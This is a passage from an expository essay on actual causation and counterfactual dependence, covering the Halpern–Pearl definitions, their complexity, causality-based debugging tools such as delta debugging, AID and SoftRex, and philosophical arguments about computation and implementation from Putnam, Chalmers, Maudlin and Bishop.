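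But the payment verdict relies on a situation in which the main service fails and the backup breaks its rule, which contradicts the program just as directly. If we exclude that situation too, p = 1 is no longer a cause. More generally, suppose we treat every broken rule as abnormal, except the override of the step we are testing. Holding a variable at its actual value then either changes nothing, because its rule would have produced that value anyway, or breaks the rule and isn't allowed. For a single step, this reduces to the but-for test.

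The ranking therefore has to use information that isn't in the program. If another company runs the backup service and it is often unavailable, a run in which both services fail is fairly ordinary, and p = 1 can be a cause. If q is a line of code that only a hardware fault could stop, such a run is very unusual, and p = 1 may not be one. This result is uncomfortable because the main service took the money in the same way in both cases.

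Normality also affects degrees of responsibility. In Chockler and Halpern's treatment of the rocks, Suzy's degree is 1 if we may suppose that Billy throws and misses. If we rule that out because his aim is perfect, we have to suppose that he doesn't throw, and her degree drops to 1/2. The modified version doesn't permit the second supposition, because Billy did throw.

### Deciding causation in a long trace

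To check one contingency, we only have to run the program again with some values fixed, but there may be a huge number to check. Halpern's proof that the problem is hard uses a model that we can write as a short program, in which F is any formula of propositional logic.

```
x0 := u
x1 := x0
x2 := x0
...
xn := x0
y  := x0 AND F(x1, x2, ..., xn)
```

With u = 0, every variable is 0. To test whether x0 = 0 is a cause of y = 0 under the modified version, we set x0 to 1. Each of x1 to xn then becomes 1 unless we hold it at 0, so choosing a contingency means choosing a truth value for each variable in F, and x0 = 0 is a cause exactly when some choice makes F true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the standard NP-complete problem. With n = 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰ contingencies, and a computer that tried a billion every second could need about 40 trillion years.

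The table shows how hard it is to decide causation in each version. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) proves the results for the updated version and reports those for the original, which Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved. Halpern proves the results for the modified version. All the results assume finitely many variables and no cycles.

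| Version | Is this variable a cause? | Is this set of variables a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, or NP-complete if every variable has only two values | The same, because a cause is always a single variable |
| Updated | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even with two values | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Unlike an NP problem, a Σ₂ᴾ problem may require solving another problem of NP difficulty just to check a proposed solution. In the updated version, for example, checking a proposed contingency includes showing that part (b) holds for every subset of W and Z. For a set of variables to be a cause, some contingency must make the result depend on it (AC2), and no smaller set may do the same (AC3). The D classes cover problems that combine two such conditions. D₁ᴾ wants one NP problem to have a solution and another to have none, and D₂ᴾ is defined the same way with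 Σ₂ᴾ problems.

The modified version looks much easier partly because it answers a narrower question. When both services charge, q = 1 is only part of a cause, so finding out whether q contributed also requires searching for the rest of the cause. Alechina and colleagues prove that deciding whether a variable is part of a cause is Σ₂ᴾ-complete in the modified version. Their proof uses only two-valued variables, for which the original version's question about a single variable is NP-complete. So the modified version can be harder to use for deciding whether a variable contributed.

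The modified version has a practical advantage for traces. The earlier versions allow contingencies that set variables to any values, and in a program with integers that could mean a very large number of values for each variable. The modified version only lets us hold a variable at the value it had in the actual run, which the trace already contains. When we test a single step, we can also ignore the variables it doesn't affect, since holding them changes nothing. Steps near the end of a run can affect fewer variables, so they take less computation to test than steps near the beginning.

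Finding a cause is easier still in some programs. Alechina and colleagues show that if all the variables are 0 or 1 and no equation contains a NOT, a computer can find a cause of a result like out = 1 in about one run per variable. It sets every variable that was 1 to 0, which removes the result, then tries restoring them one by one, keeping each restoration that doesn't bring the result back. The variables still at 0 at the end form a cause. The method works for the program where both services charge but not for the backup program, which needs a NOT to keep the backup idle. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009) reports a fast method for a related notion of cause when the causal graph is a tree and each variable has a limited number of direct causes.

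An exact search is usually infeasible for ordinary software. In *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026) note that a program with n places to intervene has on the order of 2ⁿ sets of places to search, and instead estimate responsibility from a sample of changes.

A long trace can also contain too many causes to be helpful. Suppose the countdown program started at 1,000 instead of 2. Changing almost any value of n or k, or the result of almost any loop test, would have changed the final k, so roughly 3,000 steps pass the but-for test. Each is an actual cause under all three versions of the definition, with responsibility 1, so a programmer couldn't use either the definition or the degree of responsibility to decide which step to look at first.

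## What has actual causation achieved in debugging and verification?

An exact search for actual causes is usually infeasible, so engineers who look for causes in real software use simpler methods. These differ mainly in what they intervene on, which may be values in memory, events during a run, source code or the actions of several programs. Few of these methods use the whole Halpern–Pearl definition, and the most successful use little more than the but-for test.

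### Values in memory

Zeller's method for finding cause-effect chains intervenes on the values in a program's memory. It needs an automated test, a way to access the program's state, and two comparable runs, one that fails and one that passes. The method stops both runs at corresponding points and lists the variables whose values differ. It then copies some of the passing run's values into the failing run, lets that run continue, and checks whether it still fails. A search procedure called *delta debugging* repeats this with different subsets of the variables until only a few are left. Repeating the search at several points in the run gives a chain of causes that leads to the failure.

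In Zeller's main example, version 2.95.2 of the GNU C compiler crashed while compiling a short function that contained the expression `z[0] + 1.0`. His prototype found a chain with three links before the crash. The addition of 1.0 put an addition operator into the compiler's internal representation of the function, the operator led to a cycle in a tree, and the cycle crashed the compiler. A tree shouldn't contain cycles, so a programmer can tell that the compiler had gone wrong by the third link. The method can't distinguish errors from other causes, and it also counts the addition of 1.0 as a cause, although there is nothing wrong with it.

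Comparing a failing run with a passing one leaves far fewer candidates than the roughly 3,000 steps that passed the but-for test in the countdown from 1,000. A variable is a candidate only if its value differs between the runs, and the only alternative we try is its value from the passing run. These are interchange interventions, so values copied separately may be inconsistent with each other, as with the buffer and its length. The answer also depends on which passing run we choose.

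Zeller's definition of a cause amounts to the but-for test, but his method can still find the role of `p` in the backup program if we intervene at the right time. Suppose the failure is `out = 1` in a run with `req = 1`, and the passing run has `req = 0`.

| Values copied from the passing run | Copied after line 1 | Copied after line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| req | out = 1 | out = 1 |
| p | out = 1 | out = 0 |
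| req and p | out = 0 | out = 0 |

Copying `p` alone after line 1 doesn't remove the failure, because the backup then takes the payment. Copying it after line 2 does, because the program has already computed `q` as 0 and won't compute it again. Changing `p` at this point has the same effect as holding `q` at its actual value, so the but-for test gives the Halpern–Pearl verdict without an explicit contingency.

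### Events during a run

Some programs fail only occasionally on the same input, often because the timing of their threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) changes the order in which they run. Such a program is deterministic only if we treat the timing as part of its input, and programmers usually can't reproduce the timing exactly. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) presents AID, a method for debugging these failures.

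AID's variables are *predicates*, which are true-or-false statements about a run, such as "this method returned null" or "two threads used this object at the same time". It records many successful and failed runs and keeps the predicates that are true in every failed run and false in every successful one. Many of these are only side effects of the fault, so AID intervenes to find out which ones cause the failure.

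An intervention makes a predicate false by changing how the program runs, a technique known as *fault injection*. If two threads access an object at the same time, AID can put a lock around the accesses. If a method finishes too quickly, AID can add a delay, and if it returns the wrong value, AID can replace the value with one from successful runs.

Replacing a returned value isn't always safe. If a method that should update a salary fails and returns an error, changing the error to "OK" leaves the salary as it was, and a later step may need the new one. Fariha and colleagues address this problem of hidden state, raised earlier, by asking developers to mark the methods that don't change any state. AID replaces returned values only in those methods.

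AID saves time by testing predicates in groups and using the order in which they occur. If one predicate comes before another in every run that contains both, AID treats the first as a possible cause of the second. It then makes a group of predicates false and runs the program again, several times if necessary. If the failure still occurs, AID rules out the whole group. It can also rule out a later predicate that it didn't change, if either that predicate or the failure occurs without the other. It never rules out an earlier predicate this way, since the intervention may have blocked its effect.

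Fariha and colleagues tested AID on three open-source and three Microsoft applications with known failures. The table compares AID with ordinary group testing, which does not use the order of events.

| Application | Candidate predicates | Predicates in the causal chain | Interventions with AID | Group testing, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Npgsql | 14 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Kafka | 72 | 5 | 17 | 33 |
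| Azure Cosmos DB | 64 | 7 | 15 | 42 |
| Network | 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| BuildAndTest | 25 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| HealthTelemetry | 93 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

AID needed 89 interventions in total, compared with 176 for group testing. The group testing figure is a sum of worst cases, so the typical saving may be smaller.

The explanations are probably more important than the savings. In Npgsql, which connects applications to a database, one thread increased an array index while another was reading it. The second thread then accessed a position past the end of the array, which raised an error that the application didn't handle. AID's explanation matched the one from the developer who had reported the bug. Parts of the Microsoft applications had been failing for months without their developers finding the exact causes, and the developers confirmed AID's explanations.

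These results rely on the assumption that each failure has a single root cause. AID uses the but-for test, and Fariha and colleagues say it doesn't support causes that can replace one another. Suppose two faults occur in every failed run and either is enough to cause the failure. If AID removes each fault separately, the failure still occurs both times, so AID rules out both faults. The Halpern–Pearl definition was designed partly for such cases.

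### Source code

A programmer usually wants to know which line to fix. *Mutation-based fault localisation* makes small changes to the code, called mutants, reruns the tests, and ranks places in the code by how the results change. SoftRex, a tool by Navaratnarajah and colleagues, bases such a ranking on actual causation.

The causal model of Navaratnarajah and colleagues has only two layers. The first contains a variable for each code element, such as a line or an expression, and the second contains the outcome of a failing test. Mutating an element is an intervention on its variable. The model leaves out the execution trace, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't represent the values a program computes as it runs or how those values spread.

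This removes most of what distinguishes the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. The model has no intermediate variable to hold at its actual value, as we held `q` in the backup program, and each code element keeps its actual text unless we mutate it. A cause is then a smallest set of code elements whose mutation changes the outcome. Such a model can represent two faults that must both be fixed, but it has no variable to show that one process stopped another during the run.

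An element's exact degree of responsibility in this model is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other elements we have to mutate along with it. SoftRex estimates the degree from a sample of mutants and gives less credit if a mutant changes how the test fails without making it pass. For example, the test might raise a different error or run out of time. The score is then 0.5/(0.5 + k). With k = 3, this gives

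0.5/(0.5 + 3) = 0.5/3.5 ≈ 0.143,

whereas the exact formula gives 0.25 if any change in the outcome counts. With k = 0, the new formula would give 1, so Navaratnarajah and colleagues set the score to 0.5 in that case.

SoftRex also multiplies a mutation's score by the proportion of previously passing tests that still pass, since a mutation that breaks other tests is unlikely to be a good repair. It lowers the score of mutations that change the code a lot, and in the best version, a language model trained on code measures how different the old and new code are. Each element's final score for a failing test is the highest score among its mutants.

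The main experiment used 827 bugs from 17 projects in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs whose locations are known. SoftRex and eight existing formulas ranked code using the same mutants. The table compares versions of SoftRex with BLMu, the strongest existing formula. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the faulty code, so it is higher when the faulty code is ranked nearer the top.

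| Scoring method | Bugs ranked first | Bugs in the top 10 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLMu | 89 | 270 | 0.304 |
| SoftRex, responsibility alone | 50 | 284 | 0.269 |
| SoftRex, with the penalty for broken tests | 75 | 311 | 0.335 |
| SoftRex, with both adjustments | 103 | 301 | 0.349 |

The abstract reports a 16% improvement in both mean reciprocal rank and the number of bugs ranked first (Top-1). The Top-1 figure matches the table, but the improvement in mean reciprocal rank is closer to 15%, as stated in the paper's conclusion. SoftRex was slightly worse on the average position of the faulty code, at 48.1 compared with 45.6 for BLMu.

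The improvement also depends heavily on one project, the Closure compiler. SoftRex ranked 14 Closure bugs first, while none of the eight existing formulas ranked any first. On the other 16 projects, SoftRex and BLMu each ranked 89 bugs first, but BLMu put 268 in the top 10 and SoftRex put 246. SoftRex's overall lead may therefore be due more to Closure than to a general advantage in debugging.

Responsibility alone did worse than BLMu at putting the faulty code first. This isn't a fair test of the Halpern–Pearl definition either, because each mutant changed only one line. If the lines are the code elements, k is always 0 and the score before adjustment can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. That would help explain the many ties that Navaratnarajah and colleagues observed. It would also mean that the experiment never produced scores like 0.143, which require several changes at once.

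In a smaller experiment, SoftRex generated its own mutants by replacing large blocks of code with simple values, such as 0 or 1, and dividing a block further if the replacement changed the failing test's outcome. This needed about 2.6 times fewer mutants on average. Results on the Math and Csv projects were similar to or better than those with the standard mutants, but on Gson the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.482 to 0.018.

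### Actions of several programs

When several programs interact, we may want to know which programs' actions caused a failure. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) studies this question for security protocols, which are rules for how programs should exchange messages.

In their main example, a user wants to send a password to a server and asks three notaries whether the server's public key is genuine. An attacker has substituted a different key, and all three notaries wrongly approve it. The user needs only two approvals, so they send the password, and the attacker uses it to get into the account. Changing one notary's answer would not have prevented this.

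Datta and colleagues think earlier accounts of actual causation, including Halpern and Pearl's, are insufficient because they treat causes as individual, independent events. In a protocol, programs choose sequences of actions, wait for one another's messages and may run in many orders, and an attacker may be involved. A definition of causation therefore has to specify which parts of the recorded interaction stay the same when we consider other runs.

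The first of two stages removes steps from the end of each program's part of the log until the remaining steps are just enough to guarantee the violation. Every run that starts with these steps and has the same message exchanges must break the security rule.

The second stage removes unnecessary steps from what remains by replacing each with a dummy step that returns a value. If we deleted the steps instead, a program might wait forever for a message. If the violation occurs no matter what values the dummy steps return, the steps we kept are sufficient for it. A smallest sufficient set is an actual cause.

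For example, suppose a program must never send the number 1.

```
x := 1
y := 2
z := 3
send(x)
```

The first stage keeps all four lines because sending comes last. The second stage keeps only the first and last, since the values of `y` and `z` make no difference.

In the notary example, the definition yields three separate causes, each including the user, the server, the attacker and a different pair of notaries. The user is part of every cause despite following the protocol, so Datta and colleagues treat blame as a separate question. They also prove that every violation in a broad class has at least one cause. The class excludes violations that depend on the order of unconnected actions in different threads, and therefore many of the timing faults that AID targets.

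This definition identifies the actions that were enough for the result, whereas the but-for test identifies those that were necessary. In the program where both payment services always charge, either service's action is enough to make `out` 1, so each belongs to a separate cause under this definition. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition makes the two charges parts of one cause.

The backup program is a harder case. Suppose we keep the lines for `q` and `out` and replace the line for `p` with a dummy step that can return 0 or 1. If the dummy step returns 1, `out` is 1. If it returns 0, the backup acts and `out` is still 1. The lines for `q` and `out` are therefore a smallest sufficient set, so the backup belongs to a cause even though it never took any money. All three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition avoid this result.

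### The first decisive choice

Deng and Cousot (2019), in *Responsibility Analysis by Abstract Interpretation*, also criticise counterfactual accounts. In their example, two administrators decide in turn whether someone may read a file, and both must approve. In one run, both refuse. Under the but-for test, neither refusal is a cause, because either alone would have blocked access. According to Deng and Cousot, both refusals are causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition, and so are the intermediate variables that record the result.

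They object that the first refusal had already guaranteed the result, and that the value of a variable that only passes on a result isn't freely chosen. They define a participant as responsible for a result if the participant was free to choose an input and that choice was the first to guarantee the result, so if both administrators refuse, only the first to refuse is responsible.

The answer can also depend on what an observer knows. If the second administrator doesn't know about the first refusal, from her point of view her own refusal is the first to guarantee that access will fail, and she is responsible.

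Their objection about time is less serious for a model built from an execution trace. The program changes the stored decision after the second refusal only if the first administrator approved. A variable for whether that change happens plays the same role as `rest` did when both payment services charged. With that variable, the first refusal is a cause under the modified definition, and the second is not even part of one. Deng and Cousot acknowledge that extra variables can solve the problem, but think keeping the order of events is simpler. Their other complaint, that a variable in a structural causal model has only one value, doesn't apply when each write has its own variable.

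The requirement of free choice is a more fundamental difference. Under Deng and Cousot's definition, the customer would be responsible for the payment in the backup program because `req` is the only free choice. This doesn't help someone who wants to know which service took the money, but it suits Deng and Cousot's purpose of deciding who should have permission to do what when nobody can change the code. They support the definition with worked examples but haven't built a tool to apply it.

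### Counterexamples in model checking

*Model checking* tests whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a specification. If it doesn't, the model checker can usually produce a counterexample, a run that breaks the specification. A counterexample may be long and contain many irrelevant details. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) surveys attempts to explain model-checking results with actual causation.

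One method assigns a true-or-false variable to each fact at each state in the counterexample. Setting a variable to true reverses its fact. Suppose a valve must never be open while a pump is off, but it is at steps 2 and 5. Closing the valve at step 2 isn't enough, because the run still breaks the rule at step 5. As a contingency, we close it at step 5. The run then satisfies the rule only if we also close the valve at step 2, so the open valve at step 2 is a cause. By the same reasoning, the open valve at step 5 is also a cause.

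Reversing one value in the record doesn't change the others. Closing the valve at step 2 leaves every later value as it was, even if the real system would have behaved differently. The method therefore finds changes that would make the record satisfy the specification, but the changed record may not match any possible run of the system. It can direct an engineer's attention to particular values, but it doesn't show what would have happened after an intervention on the system.

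Similar methods can explain why a system satisfies its specification. To measure *coverage*, one reverses a fact in one state of the model and checks whether the specification still holds. If two states can substitute for each other, reversing the fact in either one alone makes no difference, so coverage misses both. With the Halpern–Pearl approach, one can reverse the fact in one state as a contingency and then test the other. Baier and colleagues also describe work on software with optional features, where a cause is a smallest combination of feature settings that ensures a bug, provided that some other configuration avoids it.

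Some of the researchers in the survey think the Halpern–Pearl definition is a poor starting point for verification. They prefer definitions that work directly with execution traces and with systems made of several components. This is especially relevant to *reactive systems*, which keep responding to their surroundings instead of computing one result and stopping.

*Causality and Decision-making* (Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, 2025) develops a logic for interacting components that also gives more attention to how a system changes over time. A rule determines each component's next behaviour from its current behaviour and that of the components that influence it. An intervention replaces some of these rules from that point on. In one example, a component cycles through three behaviours, and another changes only when the first shows its second behaviour. If a new rule keeps the first component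 at its first behaviour, the other never changes. The paper applies the logic to microservices, small programs that together provide a larger service. It aims to support reasoning about decisions and doesn't measure whether the logic helps engineers explain counterexamples.

### What a successful ranking shows

Finding the code that developers later fixed is useful, but it doesn't test whether a definition of cause is correct. A bug can often be fixed in several places, and a change elsewhere may also make a failing test pass. On Defects4J, a ranking succeeds if it puts the known faulty location near the top. A method could score well by preferring small changes that break few tests, as SoftRex does, whatever definition of cause it uses.

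AID and Zeller's method provide better evidence that interventions are useful, because they found explanations of real failures and not just suspicious lines. But both rely on the but-for test, so their success doesn't favour the Halpern–Pearl definition over simpler ones. A better comparison would use failures with backup causes or several sufficient faults, and give each definition the same variables and interventions. The results would show which definition was more useful to engineers, but whether it also captured what we mean by "cause" would remain a philosophical question.

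## Why does running a computation require counterfactual dependence?

An engineer debugging a program knows which program is running, but for a sealed device or a brain, we have to work that out from the physical system. A system *implements* a computation when it carries that computation out. The simplest test for implementation is whether the system's states can be matched, in order, to the computation's states. This test only compares traces, and almost anything can be made to match a trace.

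### Putnam's rock

The best-known triviality argument is in an appendix to Hilary Putnam's 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Putnam claims that every ordinary open physical system, such as a rock, implements every *finite-state automaton*. In its simplest form, a finite-state automaton is a finite list of states with a rule that gives the next state from the current one. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

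Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven one-minute stages starting at 12:00, it goes through ABABABA. Putnam argues that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings constantly affect it. If s₁ to s₇ are the sets of total states the rock passes through in each of the seven minutes, then none of these sets overlap. Let a be the state of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let b be the state of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock goes through abababa, which matches the automaton's run.

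The same method works for other automata. The backup program with req = 1 produces p = 1, q = 0 and out = 1 in three steps, so we could attach those labels to three minutes of a rock's existence. This matters because many philosophers think that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. If a rock carries out every computation, either rocks have minds or that view is wrong, and Putnam concluded that it is wrong.

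Chalmers objects that Putnam's labels describe only what happened. To implement the automaton, the rock must go on to a state labelled B whenever it is in one labelled A, however it got there. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a total state with no label. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that a is an artificial state, made of unrelated conditions joined by "or", because he doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

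An automaton may also have rules for states that a particular run never reaches, such as a rule that takes C to D. Putnam's labels don't connect C with anything physical, so nothing about the rock makes it true that C would have led to D. Chalmers concludes that Putnam has matched one trace of the automaton but not its structure, an observation he credits to Joseph O'Rourke.

Putnam considered an objection about counterfactuals and replied that they depend on the similarity between possible worlds, which is even vaguer than what we are trying to explain. Chalmers's conditionals don't need such comparisons. They require b to follow whenever the system is in a, however it got there. We can test this in a program with a one-step intervention.

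### A program that replays its trace

A program that copies the backup program's results for req = 1 illustrates the difference between a trace and a structure.

```
p   := 1
q   := 0
out := 1
```

With req = 1, this replay program has the same trace as the backup program. With req = 0, the backup program sets all three variables to 0, but the replay program still writes 1, 0 and 1. If we keep req at 1 and set p to 0, q becomes 1 in the backup program and stays at 0 in the replay. The output is 1 in both, so someone who watched only the output would miss the difference. If we set both p and q to 0, the backup program outputs 0 and the replay outputs 1.

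The replay program therefore doesn't implement the backup program, even on the run where their traces agree. A machine running the replay program still implements a computation, the replay program itself, because the machine would write the same three constants on any input.

Trying other inputs exposes the replay, but only overriding p exposes the earlier version of the backup program with q := 0.

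### A clock and a dial

Counterfactual support alone is still too easy to achieve. Chalmers shows this with a system that contains a clock and a dial. The clock moves through the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone puts it. When the clock is at i and the dial is at j, the system is in state [i, j], and it always goes next to [i + 1, j].

We can make it implement the automaton that alternates between A and B by labeling [i, j] as A if i + j is even and as B if i + j is odd.

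| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | B | A | B | A |

The dial fixes the starting state and the clock fixes the time. Each tick adds 1 to i, so every state labelled A leads to one labelled B, and vice versa. If the dial is at 1, only the transitions in the top row actually happen. Those in the bottom row would have happened if the dial had been at 2, and they also follow the automaton's rule.

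The clock alone would be enough for this automaton, because a single run visits both A and B. We need the dial when a run misses some states. If the automaton also had states C and D that alternated with each other, we could use another dial position for them. The clock must also have infinitely many states, because otherwise its last state would have no successor. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems probably contain a suitable clock, and that even marks on a rock could serve as a dial.

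Any system with a clock and a dial implements every finite automaton that takes no input, so Putnam's conclusion holds with only a small change. Chalmers accepts this result and attributes it to the structure of these automata. Without input, each state leads along a single path that ends in a cycle, and a clock can follow any such path.

The countdown program has no input either, so if we limit the size of its numbers, a clock and a dial can implement it as an automaton of this kind. Some dial position gives the right continuation for the state in which n is 5 and k is 1 after the first pass. But no part of the device stores n, so we can move the device from one complete state to another but can't intervene on n separately from k.

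The problem remains when the automaton takes input. A clock and a dial can no longer implement it, because the clock doesn't respond to input. But if a system records every input it receives, its physical state is different for each history of inputs, and we can label each physical state with the state the automaton would have reached after that history. Chalmers shows that a system with such a record and a dial implements every finite automaton that has the same relation between inputs and outputs as the system.

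For example, one machine might output 0 for every number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the first machine, it implements the second, although it never checks whether a number is prime. Putnam had already concluded that if any system with the right behaviour implements the right automaton, a theory that defines minds by their internal organisation becomes one that defines them by behaviour.

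### States with separate parts

Chalmers's solution is to use automata whose states have parts. The state of a *combinatorial-state automaton* is a list of values, and each value has its own update rule, which can depend on the input and all the values in the previous state. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each value, and the regions must respond correctly to every combination of values. Ordinary finite automata can compute everything these automata can, because we can treat each complete list as a single state, but combinatorial-state automata are much harder to implement.

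For the backup program, the list could contain req, p, q, out and a marker for the next line. The first four can take 16 combinations of values. Only two of these can occur at any given line in ordinary runs, one for each input, but an implementation must respond correctly to all 16. A clock and a dial can't do this because they have no region for p that we could change without changing q.

The requirement of separate regions also helps us choose between variables in the earlier three-line program that computed u and v. If a machine stores u and v in separate places, w = u XOR v has no region of its own, so Chalmers's condition favours u and v over u and w.

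Chalmers worries that the condition may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can move a value from one place to another. But some condition of this kind is necessary, because if any grouping of the system's total states could count as a component, every system that implemented the ordinary automaton would also implement the combinatorial one. To handle virtual memory, he suggests finding a more complex automaton that the system implements under the strict condition, then relating that automaton mathematically to the original one.

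The condition may also be too weak. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir reports Matthias Scheutz's objection that if we may group physical states however we like, even simple systems can seem to implement complex computations. Chalmers himself describes a false implementation of a combinatorial-state automaton. Suppose three regions contain the strings a, b and c. At every step, the system joins the three strings, adds the latest input, and puts a copy of the result in each region. Each region then contains enough history for us to give it whatever label the automaton's rules require. The labels remain correct even if we change the contents of one region, because the next strings will record the change. Yet the system only joins and copies strings, and does nothing specific to that automaton.

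Chalmers replies that such a system would soon be impossibly large. The strings become at least three times as long at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. With more components they grow even faster. This rules out false implementations of long computations, but not short ones. The backup program computes p, q and out in three steps. With the five components listed above, the strings would become five times as long at each step and end at about 125 times their original length, so someone could build the system.

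To exclude these cases as well, Chalmers suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or requiring the physical states to be causally relevant. He leaves the details open. The first suggestion seems to require distinguishing uniform mechanisms from artificial combinations of mechanisms, which is close to the distinction between natural and unnatural states that he declined to use against Putnam. He wrote *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* in 1993 and published it in 2012 with only one footnote added, saying he was still largely sympathetic to its views.

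### Does every physical system compute something?

A rock may implement some computations even if it doesn't implement every one. Campbell and Yang's *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* accepts this consequence and still defends a counterfactual account of computation. On this account, a system computes a function if its states can be labelled so that, from every possible input state, it would reliably reach the state labelled with the correct output.

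The solar system meets this condition. We can label its states with the positions, velocities and masses of the planets and other bodies. If the planets had been placed somewhere else, they would still have moved according to the laws of motion, so the solar system computes those laws. By the same reasoning, every deterministic physical system computes some function, a view called *limited pancomputationalism*. Campbell and Yang's account doesn't imply Putnam's conclusion that every system computes everything.

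Critics object that we don't ordinarily say that puddles or planets compute. Campbell and Yang reply that they are analysing the technical notion that a computational theory of mind needs, not the everyday word. Another objection is that their account makes computational explanation just a kind of causal explanation, which they are happy to accept.

Campbell and Yang also argue that a well-known attempt to avoid limited pancomputationalism fails. The philosopher Jack Copeland requires a computing system to have an architecture and an algorithm, and he challenged anyone who thinks the solar system computes to describe them. Campbell and Yang do so with a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. A cell might represent one binary digit of the Earth's position. The next value of each cell depends on the whole row, and we can choose the rules in advance so that the row tracks the planets from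 any starting arrangement. The solar system then meets Copeland's conditions, so they see no reason to prefer his account to a simpler one.

Limited pancomputationalism is much less damaging than Putnam's conclusion, because it can still be false that a particular system runs a particular program. But a definition based on functions is too coarse for our question about intermediate steps. The backup program's output always equals req, so a wire from req to out computes the same function. Campbell and Yang recognise advantages in defining implementation for a whole computational system, with its internal states, but they talk about functions because Copeland does.

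Including the internal states doesn't always settle which computation a system runs either. Shagrir describes an electronic gate with two inputs. Its output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, below 2.5 volts if both inputs are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if we count voltages above 5 as 1 and the rest as 0, but it computes OR if we count voltages above 2.5 as 1. Both labellings are correct for every combination of inputs, so a network of these gates can implement two different computations at the same time.

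Shagrir agrees with Chalmers that very few systems implement any given complex automaton. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several automata, but says that whether it implements each one is an objective matter. So a device that responds correctly to every intervention may implement the backup program and others as well.

### Response to interventions

Recent accounts state the requirement in terms of interventions. Geiger and colleagues (2025) use causal abstraction, which requires corresponding interventions on the system and the computation to have corresponding results. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) say that a system implements a computation when its mechanisms make systematic differences to later states under interventions. For them, being able to match the computation to a sequence of states afterwards is not enough.

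Ma and Kanai ask which computational properties could be relevant to consciousness. They require such a property to stay the same when we rename the system's variables, to depend on how several variables constrain one another, and to show up in how the system responds to interventions on them. A recording that replays a system's states fails this test, as the replay program does, because changing an intermediate state doesn't have the effects it would have had in the original.

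They also exclude a lookup table, which stores an answer for every input. The table gives the right output for any input, but it lacks the internal organisation of the system it copies. Ma and Kanai compare such a table with a Hopfield network, in which connected units settle into stored patterns. After a small change to its state, the network returns to the same pattern, but a larger change can make it settle into another. A table of the network's answers has no internal states that respond like this.

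Ma and Kanai reply to Putnam that giving a state a new label is different from intervening on it. An experiment can refute a claim about what will happen if we change a variable, but it can't refute a new label, because the label doesn't change any prediction about the system. They accept that someone first has to choose the system's boundary, its variables and the allowed interventions. But they think evidence constrains these choices, because a bad choice leads to false predictions.

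This doesn't fully deal with Shagrir's gate, where both ways of dividing the voltages lead to true predictions. Even if we say that the gate distinguishes three ranges of voltage and that AND and OR are simplified descriptions of what it does, both descriptions are still correct, so we would need some other reason to call only one of them the gate's computation.

### Parts that never act

If implementation requires counterfactual dependence, whether a machine implements a program can depend on parts that do nothing during the run. The following program adds such parts to the replay program.

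```
if req = 1:            p := 1     otherwise:  p := req
if req = 1 and p = 1:  q := 0     otherwise:  q := req AND NOT p
if p = 1 and q = 0:    out := 1   otherwise:  out := p OR q
```

These lines give the same values as the backup program's equations in every case, including under interventions. With req = 1 and no intervention, though, the machine only checks the conditions and writes the recorded values, so it never runs the instructions after "otherwise". We could delete those instructions without changing this run, but then setting p to 0 would no longer bring in the backup service.

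Maudlin (1989) used a machine of this kind in *Computation and Consciousness* to argue against computational theories of consciousness. According to the summary in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, a machine called Klara carries out a computation that is supposed to produce consciousness. A much simpler machine, Olympia, goes through the same states, but only for one input. A supporter of the computational theory can say that Olympia isn't computing, because it couldn't respond to other inputs. Maudlin therefore puts a copy of Klara beside each of Olympia's steps. The copies take over if the input is different, but do nothing on the original input.

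As Hardcastle explains in *Conscious Computations*, Maudlin must also assume that a conscious state depends only on the physical changes in the system at the time, so adding an inert object can't affect it. On this assumption, any conscious state Olympia has is the same with or without the copies of Klara. But Olympia carries out the computation only when the copies are there. Maudlin concludes that consciousness can't depend on carrying out a computation.

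Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues for a similar conclusion by removing unused transitions one at a time. He imagines a robot whose program gives it an experience of red as it looks at a red square. He then replaces each branch in the program with the one transition that the robot actually makes. In the end, the robot goes through the same states as before, but would do so whatever it saw. If the original robot is conscious and the final one isn't, its experience must have changed at some stage, even though each replacement removed only transitions that the robot wasn't using.

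Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that both robots have the same experience. Putnam's method lets us match any open physical system to the final robot's sequence of states, so if the original robot is conscious, every such system is too.

Three replacements of this kind turn the backup program into the replay program. All four programs in the table have the same trace when req = 1.

| Program | p, q, out with req = 0 | q, out with req = 1 and do(p = 0) | out with req = 1 and do(p = 0, q = 0) |
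|---|---|---|---|
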